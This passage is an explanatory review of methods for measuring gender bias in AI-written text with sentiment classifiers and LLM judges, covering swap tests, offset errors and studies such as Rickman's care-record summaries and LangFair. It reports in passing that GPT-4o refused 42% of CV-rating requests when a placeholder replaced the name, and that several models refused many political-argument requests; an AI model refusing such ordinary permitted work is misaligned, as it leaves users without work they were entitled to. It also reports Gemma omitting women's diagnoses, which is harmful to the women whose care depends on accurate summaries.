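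The two bounds together limit how much of a measured gap the classifier can produce. Suppose the offset is at most 0.011 in either direction, the two k values differ by at most 0.05, and the average tone is 0.4. The false gap is then at most 0.011 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.031. The classifier alone could produce a measured gap of 0.02, so researchers can't attribute a gap of that size to the AI model. If the measured gap is 0.06, at least 0.029 of it must come from a real difference in tone.

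## Studies that scored AI text with sentiment classifiers

In 2019, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind used sentiment scores to compare what language models write about women and men. They wrote ten sentence openings with a slot for a first name, such as "My coworker, NAME, is a" and "In this movie, NAME is", and filled the slot with 17 female and 17 male names. A language model then wrote 1,000 continuations for each combination of opening and name, or 340,000 in all. The researchers needed this many because language models choose words partly at random, so two continuations of the same opening can get quite different scores.

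### Comparing distributions of scores

To compare two names, Huang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance described earlier. As a formula, it is

W = average over τ of |P(S₁ > τ) − P(S₂ > τ)|

S₁ and S₂ are the scores of the texts about the two names, P(S₁ > τ) is the share of the first name's texts that score above the threshold τ, and τ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose two texts about Emily both score 0.5, and two texts about Jake score 0.2 and 0.8. Both averages are 0.5, so the score gap is 0. But at any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8, the two shares differ by one half. These thresholds make up 60% of the range, so the distance is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

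The distance therefore detects when a model writes blandly about women and in extremes about men, which a comparison of averages would miss. However, it has no sign, so it doesn't show which gender gets the more positive text. It can't fall below zero, so chance alone puts it above zero. If scores ranged evenly from 0 to 1, two samples of 1,000 texts about the same name would be about 0.014 apart on average.

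For gender as a whole, the study compares the distribution of scores for each gender's names with the distribution for all names together, then averages the two distances. Because there are 17 names of each gender, this average is exactly half the distance between the distributions for women's and men's names, so a reported value of 0.01 means that those two distributions are 0.02 apart.

### Three scorers, and one that also supplied training labels

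Huang and colleagues scored every continuation with three scorers: Google's commercial classifier, a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, and the p / (p + n) word count. They also had two people rate each of 100 generated sentences. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.79 for the BERT classifier, 0.75 for Google's and 0.67 for the word count. With only 100 sentences, the 95% interval for the BERT figure runs from about 0.70 to 0.85, so the study can't establish which of the two classifiers is better.

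These correlations don't show that a scorer treats women and men alike. If a scorer added 0.02 to every text about a woman, and scores otherwise had a standard deviation of 0.3, its correlation with human ratings would fall by less than 0.001. Human ratings of the texts about each gender would be a better check. The researchers did this check for designers and accountants and for Libya and Iceland, but not for female and male names.

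The main aim of the study was to reduce the differences by further training. One of its methods uses a small additional classifier, which predicts from the language model's internal numbers how positive a text will be. Training then penalises the language model when this prediction changes with the name:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × (difference between the predictions for the two names)

A larger λ gives more weight to equal sentiment and less to predicting the next word. The small classifier learned from about 29 million news sentences that Google's classifier had labelled as clearly positive or negative. Any gender bias in Google's labels could therefore pass into the language model. Suppose Google's classifier scores texts about women 0.02 too high. A language model that learns to equalise these scores will write slightly less positively about women, and the difference will no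 longer appear in Google's scores. Partly for this reason, the researchers also measured the results with the other two scorers.

The size of the distances between names depended on the scorer, since each uses its scale differently. With all three scorers, the further training reduced the distances, and a larger λ mostly reduced them more. The word count result is the most informative, because its word list doesn't include pronouns or first names. The distance has no sign, so these results don't show whether all three scorers would have rated the same gender's text as more positive.

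Part of the improvement on the two classifiers may also come from the model outputs mentioning the tested names less often. Before the further training, 28% of the news model's continuations and 53.5% of the Wikipedia model's mentioned these names. With the largest λ, the shares fell to 13.5% and 11.1%. If names affect a classifier's scores, its offset error shrinks when fewer texts contain them, even if the model's treatment of women and men doesn't change.

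### Sentiment and regard

The sentiment of a sentence can differ from how favourably it portrays the person in it. "She laughed with delight as she spent her mother's savings" has cheerful wording but presents the woman badly, while "He stayed with the dying patients through a terrible night" presents the man well despite its bleak wording. A sentiment classifier may score both sentences correctly and still be misleading as a measure of how a model portrays women and men.

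Sheng and colleagues introduced regard in 2019 to deal with this problem. *Decoding Biases* (Kumar, Sahay and colleagues, 2024), for example, measures regard with a BERT model fine-tuned for the purpose. Like any other classifier of this kind, that model can have an offset error, so a researcher who switches from sentiment to regard still needs to run a swap test.

### Testing the scorers on care records

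Rickman ran such a test before comparing AI summaries of women's and men's care records. The study started with records of 3,046 older people in London and ended with 617, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. Each is a social worker's 200- to 500-word description of a person's needs. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, corrected the spelling and punctuation, then rewrote each record for the other gender. Rickman kept only pairs in which both versions had the same number of sentences and, apart from gendered words, the same number of words in each sentence.

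Rickman tested three classifiers on these pairs: the regard classifier, SiEBERT (a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 15 collections of reviews and social media posts) and a multilingual model built on DistilBERT. The multilingual model is not the DistilBERT film-review classifier from Hugging Face.

Rickman's working paper gives the results of the test, here with the signs reversed so that a positive number means a higher score for the female version:

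| Scorer | Average score | Female minus male | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regard | 0.320 | −0.0006 | 0.0004 |
| SiEBERT | 0.400 | −0.0006 | 0.0013 |
| DistilBERT-based | 0.665 | +0.0071 | 0.0002 |

The DistilBERT-based classifier scored the male versions 0.0071 lower. The difference is small but very consistent (t = −29.5). The male versions scored lower both in records originally about women and in records originally about men, so Llama 3's rewriting can't be the main cause. Rickman dropped this classifier and kept the other two, which showed no significant difference.

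The working paper prints the same figures for two analyses, one meant to treat each sentence separately and the other to average the sentence scores in each record. The p-values fit a sample of 617 records, not several thousand sentences, so both tables evidently show the record-level results. The record-level analysis is more relevant because a summary and its counterpart may have different numbers of sentences, so Rickman could only compare averages. The DistilBERT-based classifier also fails a separate sentence-by-sentence test in the same paper, while the other two pass.

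The standard errors also give 95% intervals for the offsets of the two accepted scorers, −0.0014 to 0.0003 for Regard and −0.0031 to 0.0019 for SiEBERT. On text like these records, neither scorer is likely to raise women's scores by more than 0.002 relative to men's.

### The gaps in the summaries

Rickman then scored summaries by two language models released in 2024, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two from 2019, BART and T5. The published study reports these gaps between the female and male versions:

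| Summarising model | Gap on Regard | Gap on SiEBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +0.0069 | +0.0420 |
| Llama 3 | −0.0021 | −0.0055 |
| BART | −0.0036 | +0.0094 |
| T5 | −0.0049 | −0.0100 |

Both scorers rated Gemma's summaries as more positive about women. Llama 3's gaps were not significant. To check how much the results depended on particular records, Rickman drew 1,000 new samples from the 617 records, with replacement, and reran the analysis on each. Gemma's gap was significant in 962 samples on Regard and in all 1,000 on SiEBERT. Llama 3's was significant in 32 and 40, slightly fewer than the 50 expected by chance.

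The offsets from the earlier test are far too small to explain Gemma's gaps. The upper ends of the two intervals, 0.0003 and 0.0019, are each less than 5% of the corresponding gap. Regard's small negative gaps are less certain, because an offset of −0.0014 would account for two-thirds of Llama 3's gap and more than a quarter of T5's.

If the classifier that Rickman rejected responded to gendered words in the summaries as it did in the records, it would have added about 0.007 to every model's gap. That is as large as Gemma's gap on Regard and in the same direction, so Llama 3 would probably have appeared to favour women too.

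The raw numbers are on different scales, so comparing them requires a common unit. The standard errors in the working paper imply that average scores vary between records with a standard deviation of about 0.07 on both Regard and the DistilBERT-based classifier, and about 0.18 on SiEBERT. In standard deviations, the rejected classifier's error is about 0.11, and Gemma's gap on the two accepted scorers is about 0.10 (Regard) and 0.24 (SiEBERT). The error is still about as large as Gemma's gap on Regard and nearly half its gap on SiEBERT.

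The test on the records measured only how the scorers respond to gendered words in social workers' prose. The summaries are shorter and may contain more gendered words per sentence. Repeating the swap test on a few hundred summaries would show whether the offsets stay small.

### Two accepted scorers that barely agree

The two scorers that passed the swap test, Regard and SiEBERT, were not interchangeable. Their scores for the summaries were almost uncorrelated (0.09). When Rickman removed the limit of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), the average score rose by 0.045 on Regard but fell by 0.084 on SiEBERT.

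Some disagreement between sentiment and regard scores is to be expected. "Mrs Smith has dementia and can't wash without help" describes something bad, but it isn't unfavourable to Mrs Smith. A longer summary has room for more diagnoses, which could lower its sentiment score without lowering its regard score. Neither classifier was trained on care records, so part of the disagreement may also be error. Rickman notes that no sentiment classifier for such records exists, and that building one would require someone to decide how negative each condition is.

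Regard rated BART's male summaries higher than its female ones, while SiEBERT rated the female ones higher. Both results were borderline, since the gap was significant in only 331 of the 1,000 new samples on Regard and 430 on SiEBERT. Another analysis, with more conservative standard errors, found no significant gap for BART or T5 on either scorer. The very low correlation between the two scorers is a stronger reason than these opposite gaps not to treat either score as the tone of a summary.

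The two scorers did agree on Gemma. Because they have so little in common, their agreement suggests that Gemma's summaries of women's and men's records differ in at least two ways, rather than confirming a single finding twice. The scores alone don't show what those differences are.

### What the words showed

Counting words gave a clearer answer and avoided the errors of a sentiment classifier. Both versions of a record contain the same health terms, so any difference in how often the summaries use them comes from the summarising model. Gemma used 4.7% more physical health terms in the men's summaries than in the women's (15,065 against 14,391) and 8.1% more mental health terms (3,623 against 3,351). Llama 3 showed no significant difference in any category or single word.

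Gemma also used blunter language about men. It described men as "disabled" 18 times and women once, and used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. It more often described men as having a "complex" medical history and women as managing "despite" their problems. In one pair, it wrote "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" for the man and "subsequent health complications" for the woman.

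The difference comes mostly from Gemma leaving out the woman's diagnoses rather than inventing the man's. Rickman checked the summaries by all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a term that wasn't in the record.

Gemma's more positive summaries about women may harm them. Councils allocate care according to need, so a summary that leaves out a woman's illnesses may get her less care. Someone who saw only the sentiment scores might wrongly conclude that Gemma treats women better.

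The word counts also suggest a possible detection error that the swap test couldn't reveal. Gemma often began women's summaries by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", and men's by describing the person. Across 3,702 Gemma summaries for each gender, the word "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, or about 1.4 and 0.7 times per summary. SiEBERT has no neutral label, so it must label a sentence describing the document as positive or negative.

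Suppose, hypothetically, that each summary has six sentences and "text" appears no more than once in a sentence. The women's summaries would then have about ten percentage points more sentences containing the word. If SiEBERT labelled all of these sentences positive, but only 65% of the others, they alone would create a gap of 0.10 × 0.35, or about 0.035, which is most of Gemma's gap of 0.042. This would not be an error if readers agreed with the classifier, and they may also find a vague sentence about care needs less bleak than "Mr Smith is unable to meet his needs". Scoring a few hundred of these sentences with SiEBERT and having people rate them would settle the question.

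The word counts would still be valid even if SiEBERT's gap were mostly an error of this kind. Rickman also repeated the study on about 400 artificial care notes and found the same main pattern, with differences for Gemma and none for Llama 3. Both sets of records cover one kind of care, and they come from or imitate the records of a single local authority. The models are also small and date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the models that companies would use for summaries now.

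### Disagreement between automatic measures

*Decoding Biases* shows that automatic measures can conflict on ordinary chatbot replies. The researchers, mostly from Intel, used Llama 3 to write statements meant to provoke a biased reply, and a gender-swapped version of each. Six chatbots replied to about 500 such statements. The team scored the replies with VADER, the regard classifier, the toxicity classifier Perspective and an LLM judge.

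For part of the material, three people also compared the replies to the two versions of a statement and judged whether they conveyed different ideas. The table shows VADER's scores next to these human judgements:

| Chatbot | VADER, female minus male | Average VADER difference without its sign | Pairs with different ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.002 | 0.202 | 26.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | +0.014 | 0.183 | 15.2% |
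| Llama 2 70B | +0.014 | 0.165 | 9.1% |
| Mixtral | −0.05 | 0.246 | 9.3% |
| Mistral | −0.03 | 0.216 | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | −0.03 | 0.203 | 5.1% |

The third column is the paper's "sentiment gap". It presumably ignores the sign of each difference, because GPT-4's average scores of 0.82 and 0.79 couldn't otherwise give a gap of 0.203. This makes the figure hard to interpret, because a chatbot's two replies to the same question will also get different scores, and these random differences don't cancel out in the average when their signs are ignored. To find the part due to gender, a researcher would have to subtract the average difference between two replies to the same version of a question.

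The ranking of the chatbots by sentiment gap is almost unrelated to the human ranking (a rank correlation of −0.09). Mixtral has the largest sentiment gap but is near the bottom in the human judgements. VADER and the regard classifier sometimes gave higher scores to different genders. For GPT-4, VADER rated the replies to the male versions as more positive, while the regard classifier rated them as slightly less favourable. For Llama 2 13B, it was the other way round. Most of these differences were small, so chance may explain some of the conflicts.

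A more basic problem is that a sentiment classifier can't detect a difference in what a chatbot agrees to if the chatbot is equally polite both times. Llama 2 7B received the statement that a boy is naturally more inclined towards science than a girl, and the same statement with the two swapped. It politely rejected the claim favouring the boy but accepted the one favouring the girl and listed phrases to support it. VADER gave the two replies 0.99 and 0.995, almost the highest possible score, because both were long and full of pleasant words. The regard classifier's positive score was 0.80 higher for the reply to the claim favouring the girl.

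The human raters judged whether the replies conveyed different ideas, not whether one was warmer, so VADER could disagree with them and still measure tone well. The human figures also come from a sample that is atypical of the chatbots' replies, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs on which VADER and the LLM judge disagreed. The sample has only about 100 pairs per chatbot, so the differences between Llama 2 70B, Mixtral and Mistral amount to less than one pair. In a related task, people who rated single replies agreed with each other only slightly.

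The study shows that which chatbot looks most biased can depend on the measure used. Similarly, in Rickman's study, one scorer gave longer summaries more positive scores and the other gave them more negative scores.

### Default scorers in testing software

Software packages now let developers run such comparisons without choosing or testing a scorer themselves. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a free package from the American health company CVS Health. The developer supplies prompts and access to a language model. The package makes a female and a male version of each prompt that contains gendered words, collects the replies and calculates several measures of how much the two sets of replies differ. One of these is the Wasserstein distance between their sentiment scores, which Huang and colleagues introduced for this purpose.

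LangFair scores sentiment with VADER by default. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of LangFair*, a later version added SiEBERT as a second option. Developers can also supply another classifier, including the one Rickman rejected. The LangFair paper describes no step for testing a classifier before the package uses it.

VADER is a fairly safe default for avoiding offset errors because it is a word-list program. But it was also one of the tools that missed more emotion in men's posts on TalkLife than in women's, and the boy-and-girl example shows that it may barely distinguish between long, polite replies. SiEBERT has passed a swap test on care records, which is some evidence in its favour, but a developer scoring customer-service chats would need to repeat the test on those.

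LangFair has a remedy for offset errors but doesn't apply it to sentiment. CVS Health's *Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, a guide to the software, explains that LangFair masks gendered or racial words by default when it measures how many words two replies have in common. The guide describes no such masking for sentiment scores, where the same words can cause an offset. Bouchard advises developers to test a classifier on a sample of their own kind of text before they trust its scores. He looked through examples from his experiments and found no systematic failures, but reading examples is unlikely to reveal an offset of 0.01.

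The guide's example results also show how hard small values are to interpret. The guide compares replies to about 240 prompts that mention white, Black, Hispanic or Asian people, and reports distances between 0.005 and 0.012. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.012 with so few replies. One of the largest individual differences, 0.655, is between the replies "media limited?" and "media accurate?", which differ by one word unrelated to race.

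A value near zero doesn't prove equal treatment either. LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, includes a LangFair example for gender in its documentation. The male and female replies have a sentiment distance of only 0.001, but they score just 0.52 on a 0-to-1 measure of shared wording. The differences may be harmless, as they often are between two replies to the same prompt, or they may resemble those between the two replies about science. VADER would score the replies almost the same in either case.

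*Metrics*, from the FairLangProc package, lists measures that check AI-written text for harmful or stereotypical words. Like Rickman's word counts, they avoid the errors of a sentiment classifier, but they can only find words that are on their lists.

Developers who want a sentiment score from LangFair can apply its masking function to the replies themselves and score them with and without masking. They should also keep the average score for each gender, because the change in the gap between these averages estimates the offset. The Wasserstein distance can't provide that estimate because it has no sign.

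## Experiments on language models used as judges

A researcher who doesn't trust a sentiment classifier can use an LLM judge instead, but the judge may react to gendered words too. Most swap tests of LLM judges concern tasks other than tone scoring, such as rating advice or job applicants, and a judge that ignores "she" in those tasks may still react to it when scoring tone.

### Messages to women and men

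Pauli and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on tone, using GPT-4o as the judge. They gave thirteen models 150 requests for persuasive messages to a woman or a man, and 150 requests for political arguments "targeting a female audience" or "targeting a male audience". All thirteen models answered the message requests, but GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 refused between 43% and 77% of the argument requests, which left ten models for that part.

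For each category j, one of 19, the main result is the average of GPT-4o's scores ε (from −3 to 3) over all n pairs:

D_j = Σε_i / n

A positive D means the texts for women show more of the quality. GPT-4o rated the texts for women as more affectionate, polite, emotional and concerned with the relationship, and the texts for men as more direct, focused on the task and reliant on logical argument. Every model's texts differed in this stereotyped way, though some much more than others.

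The judging instructions told GPT-4o to avoid a score of 0 where possible and to report even a minor difference as 1 or −1. This helps it pick up subtle differences in wording, but it also pushes it to choose between texts that are practically equivalent, where a "sir" or a "bro" could decide the score.

Pauli and colleagues checked the judge on the texts by one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest check was to count words, which doesn't require a judge. "Wonderful" appeared 12 times in the messages to women and 3 times in those to men, while "hey" appeared 16 times for women and 32 for men. In the arguments, "family" appeared 62 times for women and 32 for men, and "freedom" 14 times for women and 35 for men. The texts therefore differ in a direction that fits the judge's scores.

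Two volunteers also read each pair of messages, and three paid workers read each pair of arguments. These readers chose the texts for women significantly more often when asked which was warmer, more emotional or more focused on togetherness, and the texts for men significantly more often when asked which was more practical, direct or focused on facts.

However, the readers rarely agreed on individual pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.1 to 0.2. The human check therefore supports the direction of the average difference, but not its size or the judge's score for any one pair. The readers also apparently saw the gendered words, so they may have reacted to the same words as the judge.

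### What a rank correlation can miss

To test whether GPT-4o was reacting to gendered words, Pauli and colleagues replaced them by hand with neutral ones, such as "human" for "man" or "woman", and had GPT-4o compare the texts again. The rank correlation between the 19 averages before and after the replacement was 0.991 for the messages and 0.987 for the arguments, so they conclude that gendered words don't strongly bias the judge.

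A rank correlation depends only on the order of the categories. With no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places a category moves and n is 19. A value of 0.991 means, for example, that five pairs of neighbouring categories changed places. The formula contains no information about how large the averages are. The following invented numbers show two ways in which gendered words could distort the scores without affecting the correlation:

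| Category | D without gendered words | D if gendered words add 0.20 everywhere | D if gendered words double each difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affectionate | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Polite | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Formal | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Logical | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Direct | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.60 |

All three columns have the same order, so the rank correlation between any two of them is 1. In the third column, a uniform offset makes the texts for women appear more logical than the texts for men, although the texts for men are more logical. In the last column, half of every measured difference comes from the judge's reaction to gendered words.

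The doubling is the more plausible error, because a judge that associates women with warmth and men with directness would exaggerate both differences. There is little reason to expect a judge to rate texts for women higher on every quality.

Another test by Pauli and colleagues shows that the total gender gap can change a lot even when the rank correlation is high. GPT-5 mini wrote messages in 15 languages other than English, and GPT-4o judged each message in the original language and in English translation. For Vietnamese, the rank correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.92, but the total gender gap (the sum of the absolute values of the 19 averages) differed by 52%. Comparing the total gap with and without gendered words would show how much those words contribute to it.

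The result for messages is also less impressive than it looks, because only 11% of the messages to women and 13% of those to men contained gendered words. At least three-quarters of the pairs were therefore unchanged, which made a high correlation almost certain. The rarity of gendered words also limits the offset. Even if a gendered word always moved a comparison by a whole point in the same direction, the average for a category would shift by at most 0.24.

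The arguments are a much better test because 98% of those for women and 73% of those for men contained gendered words. If these words had caused all the differences between the arguments, neutralising the texts would have left only noise, and the order of the categories would probably have changed a lot. The correlation of 0.987 makes it very unlikely that the words were the only cause. The finding with GPT-4o that the arguments differ in a stereotyped way therefore seems sound, but the size of the difference is less certain.

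Pauli and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second judge, Qwen2.5 72B. The rank correlations with GPT-4o's results were 0.852 for messages and 0.814 for arguments. This agreement makes it less likely that the results reflect quirks of GPT-4o alone, but two judges trained on similar text could share the same association between women and warmth.

### The quality of an answer

Most swap tests on the quality of a text are small additions to studies on other topics. Rai and Kovashka (2026), in *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books*, trained a model to comment on videos of rock climbers. LLM judges rated how specific the comments were (1 to 4) and how easy they were to act on (1 to 3). To check for gender bias, Rai and Kovashka wrote a "he" and a "she" version of 20 comments from an existing collection. GPT-4o's scores showed no difference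 between the two versions.

A test of 20 texts can miss a sizable bias. If changing the pronoun altered the score of 14% of all such comments, a random sample of 20 would contain no changes about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If each of those changes were one point in the same direction, the average gap would be 0.14, or nearly 5% of the specificity scale, which is more than the average differences in the 2018 competition. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of scores change, a tester would need about 300 texts with no changes.

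The scores are also whole numbers, so a pronoun's slight effect on a judge's score stays hidden unless the comment is close to the boundary between two scores. Rai and Kovashka suggest that specificity depends on the structure of a comment and that more abstract ratings, such as sentiment, might show a bias. Their result is therefore weak evidence about tone. It also applies to GPT-4o, but they chose the smaller GPT-4o mini as their judge after comparing it with another model.

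Research on other biases in LLM judges goes back at least to *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues. More recent work tries to find them automatically. In *BIASSCOPE* (2026), Lai, Ou and colleagues start with pairs of answers, one better than the other. A second language model rewrites the worse answer to exploit a suspected bias, for instance by making it longer. If the judge then picks the worse answer more often than before, the program counts the bias as real. The second model also reads the judge's explanations of its mistakes and suggests further biases to test.

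In one experiment, Lai and colleagues started the search with five social biases, including a preference for certain pronouns and a reaction to names. They ran one round on three judges, versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Nearly all the biases the program found concerned other things, such as length, detail or complexity. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that social biases hardly affect these judges.

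That conclusion is too strong for gender. Pronoun bias and name bias were on the list that started the search, and the experiment didn't measure how often a pronoun or name changed a verdict. As described, the program also discards suggestions already on its list, so these two biases would probably not have appeared in the results even if the judges had them. A judge that prefers an answer because it says "she" is also unlikely to give that as its reason. The program tests each bias on questions about general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming, where a pronoun has little chance to affect the verdict.

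In its main experiment, the program found a "stereotype bias" in the judge Qwen3 8B. Rewriting the worse answers to exploit this bias raised the judge's error rate from 36.7% to 37.5%, or about five more errors in 620 pairs. Longer answers raised it to 43.5%.

Developers also train reward models to score answers, then use those scores to train chatbots. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested prompted judges and reward models for 12 biases and found severe biases in most of them. On its overall measure, three reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 11.4 to 26.6, so models built on the same base can differ by more than a factor of two. An overall figure doesn't show how a reward model responds to "she" and "he". A swap test would, and it is worth running before using the reward model to train a chatbot, because the chatbot may learn the same preferences.

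### Job applicants with a woman's or a man's name

Much larger swap tests exist for judgements about people. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert 60 real American CVs into the standard Japanese format. They gave each CV female and male first names, such as Honoka and Haruto, with the same surname, Sato. Five language models rated the applicants from 1 to 10 for jobs as a finance manager, secretary, doctor or nurse.

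Over 2,976 pairs, the applicants with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average (95% interval 0.121 to 0.203). This is 1.8% of the scale. Since the scores are whole numbers, it could mean that, in every hundred pairs, the woman scored one point higher in 16 more pairs than the man did. The difference depended heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Average difference divided by its standard deviation |
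|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.343 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.310 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.153 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 |

Only Llama's difference was too small to be significant. GPT-4o, which Pauli and colleagues and Rai and Kovashka also used, had the largest difference. The direction was the same for management and clerical jobs, and matched several earlier hiring studies in English. Hoffstedde and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for older biases against women when they trained the models on human feedback, but their experiment can't show the cause.

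They also tried two remedies. The first was an instruction to disregard the applicant's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The average difference fell from 0.162 to 0.137, a change small enough to be due to chance. Another wording might work better, but a researcher shouldn't assume that a judge of tone will ignore gender when told to.

The second remedy was to replace the name with a placeholder. This removed nearly the whole difference, because the two versions of a CV were then identical. But 17% of these identical pairs still received different scores, even though the researchers had set the models to give the most repeatable output. The standard deviation of these random differences was 0.57, compared with about 0.74 for the pairs with names. Much of the difference between any two scores from an LLM judge may therefore be noise, so a swap test needs many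 pairs or repeated runs.

GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests when a bracketed placeholder replaced the name. Anyone who neutralises texts before giving them to an LLM judge should count the refusals and may do better with an ordinary phrase such as "the applicant".

*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) tested moral judgements using 550 sentences that people had labelled as describing fair or unfair behaviour. It made 27 versions of each by changing the pronoun, gender, number or name, and gave all 14,850 to nine language models from the Grok, GPT, Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral families. The models' accuracy varied significantly with gender and pronoun. Some changes, such as from "I" to "they", involve more than gender, so the overall variation between versions doesn't measure gender bias alone.

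### Ratings of social attraction

*How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) found no effect of gender on judgements about people, but its main test could easily have missed one. The researchers wrote profiles of six employees at an AI start-up, ranging from pleasant to thoroughly unpleasant. Fourteen language models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, rated from 1 to 7 how much each person seemed like a potential friend. The researchers then changed the names and pronouns, so that Dominic became Dominique, and collected new ratings. The average was 4.22 for the original profiles and 4.21 for the changed ones.

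The original and changed sets each contained equal numbers of women and men. If a judge added 0.2 to the rating of every woman's profile, three of the six ratings would rise in the original set, and the other three would rise in the changed set. Both averages would rise by 0.1, and the difference between them would still be zero. The comparison can therefore detect that changing gender matters more for some profiles than others, but not a general preference for women or men. Subtracting the male version's rating from the female version's for each profile would reveal such a preference, and Mahmud and colleagues have published the ratings needed.

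A second test doesn't have this problem. The same models rated a profile of "Alex Wilson" with three sets of pronouns. The average rating was 5.39 with "he", 5.28 with "she" and 5.32 with "they", and the differences were not significant. But the 0.11 gap between "he" and "she" is 1.8% of the scale's six-point range, the same percentage as in the hiring study, though in the opposite direction. One profile and 14 models are too few to distinguish a difference of this size from chance.

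The researchers also asked 198 people to rate the six profiles. The language models put the profiles in nearly the same order but used more of the scale. People rated the two most attractive original profiles 2.97 points higher on average than the two least attractive ones, and the models rated them about 3.95 points higher. A judge like this has a k above 1 in the equation for the score gap, so it would exaggerate a real difference between texts for women and men.

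### Why a judgement about a person is not a judgement about tone

In the hiring study, the name identified the person being rated. A language model may have learned to expect more from a woman than from a man with the same CV, or to favour women for the sake of fairness. It can then give her a higher score without interpreting the CV differently. Tone, however, depends on a message's wording. "Thanks, that was a huge help" is equally warm whether the recipient is Honoka or Haruto, and there is no particular reason to expect a judge that prefers female applicants to rate the message to Honoka higher.

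The effect could go the other way. If a judge applies a higher standard of warmth to messages to women, it may give a plain message to a woman a lower warmth score than the same message to a man. So neither the 0.162 figure nor its direction is useful for correcting tone scores.

The two tasks overlap when the text describes someone. A researcher may want a rating of how favourable a reference letter is, but the judge may partly rate the candidate instead. Limiting the prompt to the letter's wording may reduce this problem, and a swap test on the letters would show whether it did. The hiring study does show that a first name alone can change an LLM judge's score, so any claim that names don't affect tone scores needs evidence too.

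### Documents written in response to two styles of request

LLM judges may well make detection errors too, since the nine language models in the TalkLife study missed more emotion in men's posts than in women's. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) come closest to testing style with AI-written documents, but they set out to study the model that writes, not the judge.

In one experiment, GPT-4 rewrote each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style had features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other was direct and used "I". For example, a request for help with a cover letter became "maybe we could work together to sort of polish up this introduction cover letter" in one version and "Compose an opening cover letter" in the other. Several models then answered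 both versions, and their answers to the women-associated requests were generally simpler and less formal.

For a small part of this material, GPT-4 also served as the judge. It saw the two documents in random order, without being told about the requests, and chose the author who seemed more competent, smarter, more senior and more powerful:

| Judgement | Men-associated request wins | Women-associated request wins | Tie |
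|---|---|---|---|
| More competent | 25 | 11 | 67 |
| Smarter | 28 | 13 | 64 |
| More senior | 45 | 34 | 26 |
| More powerful | 39 | 34 | 32 |

Excluding ties, the documents from men-associated requests won about 69% of the comparisons on competence and 68% on intelligence. If the judge had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time on each question. Because there were four questions, and each was another chance for an uneven split, these results are at most suggestive. The differences in seniority and power could easily be due to chance.

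Van Koevering and Field call the test preliminary. It covers 105 pairs of documents, all written by GPT-4. Of these, 78 are pairs of job applications and 27 are pairs of resignation letters, and none are emails. GPT-4 judged each pair only once, at a setting that makes its answers vary.

Even a clear result wouldn't show that the judge was biased, because the two documents in a pair differ, and the more formal one may seem more competent to human readers too. In one example from the study, the answer to the women-associated request begins "I'd be happy to help you" and discusses the draft before presenting it, while the other answer starts with the email. A judge that mistakes such an introduction for part of the document could reasonably find its writer less professional.

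Van Koevering and Field also added instructions such as "Sign off as" followed by a woman's or man's name. The names had almost no effect on the complexity or style of the answers, but the phrasing of the request did have an effect. This experiment tested the model writing the answers, so it doesn't contradict the hiring study, where names changed the judge's scores.

### Agreement with human ratings

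In *Decoding Biases*, Kumar and colleagues found that an LLM judge came much closer than VADER to people's ranking of six chatbots. The chatbots replied to paired provocative statements about women and men. The judge, GPT-4o, rated the gender bias in each reply from 0 (none) to 5 (extreme) and gave a one-line explanation. For each chatbot, the researchers then averaged the difference between the two ratings in each pair.

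This average was 0.69 for Llama 2 7B, 0.67 for both Llama 2 13B and Mistral, 0.59 for Mixtral, 0.56 for Llama 2 70B and 0.52 for GPT-4. The human raters' ranking, based on how often the two replies conveyed different ideas, was the same apart from the tie. The judge's rank correlation with the human raters is 0.99, compared with −0.09 for VADER. A random ranking would match this closely about once in 360 attempts.

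But the comparison has only six chatbots, and three of them are almost tied in the human ranking. The judge's averages, like VADER's sentiment gaps, seem to be based on the size of each difference, regardless of its sign. For Llama 2 7B, the average bias rating was 0.82 for replies to the female versions and 0.71 for the male versions. These differ by only 0.11, so most of the 0.69 average difference must come from differences in both directions.

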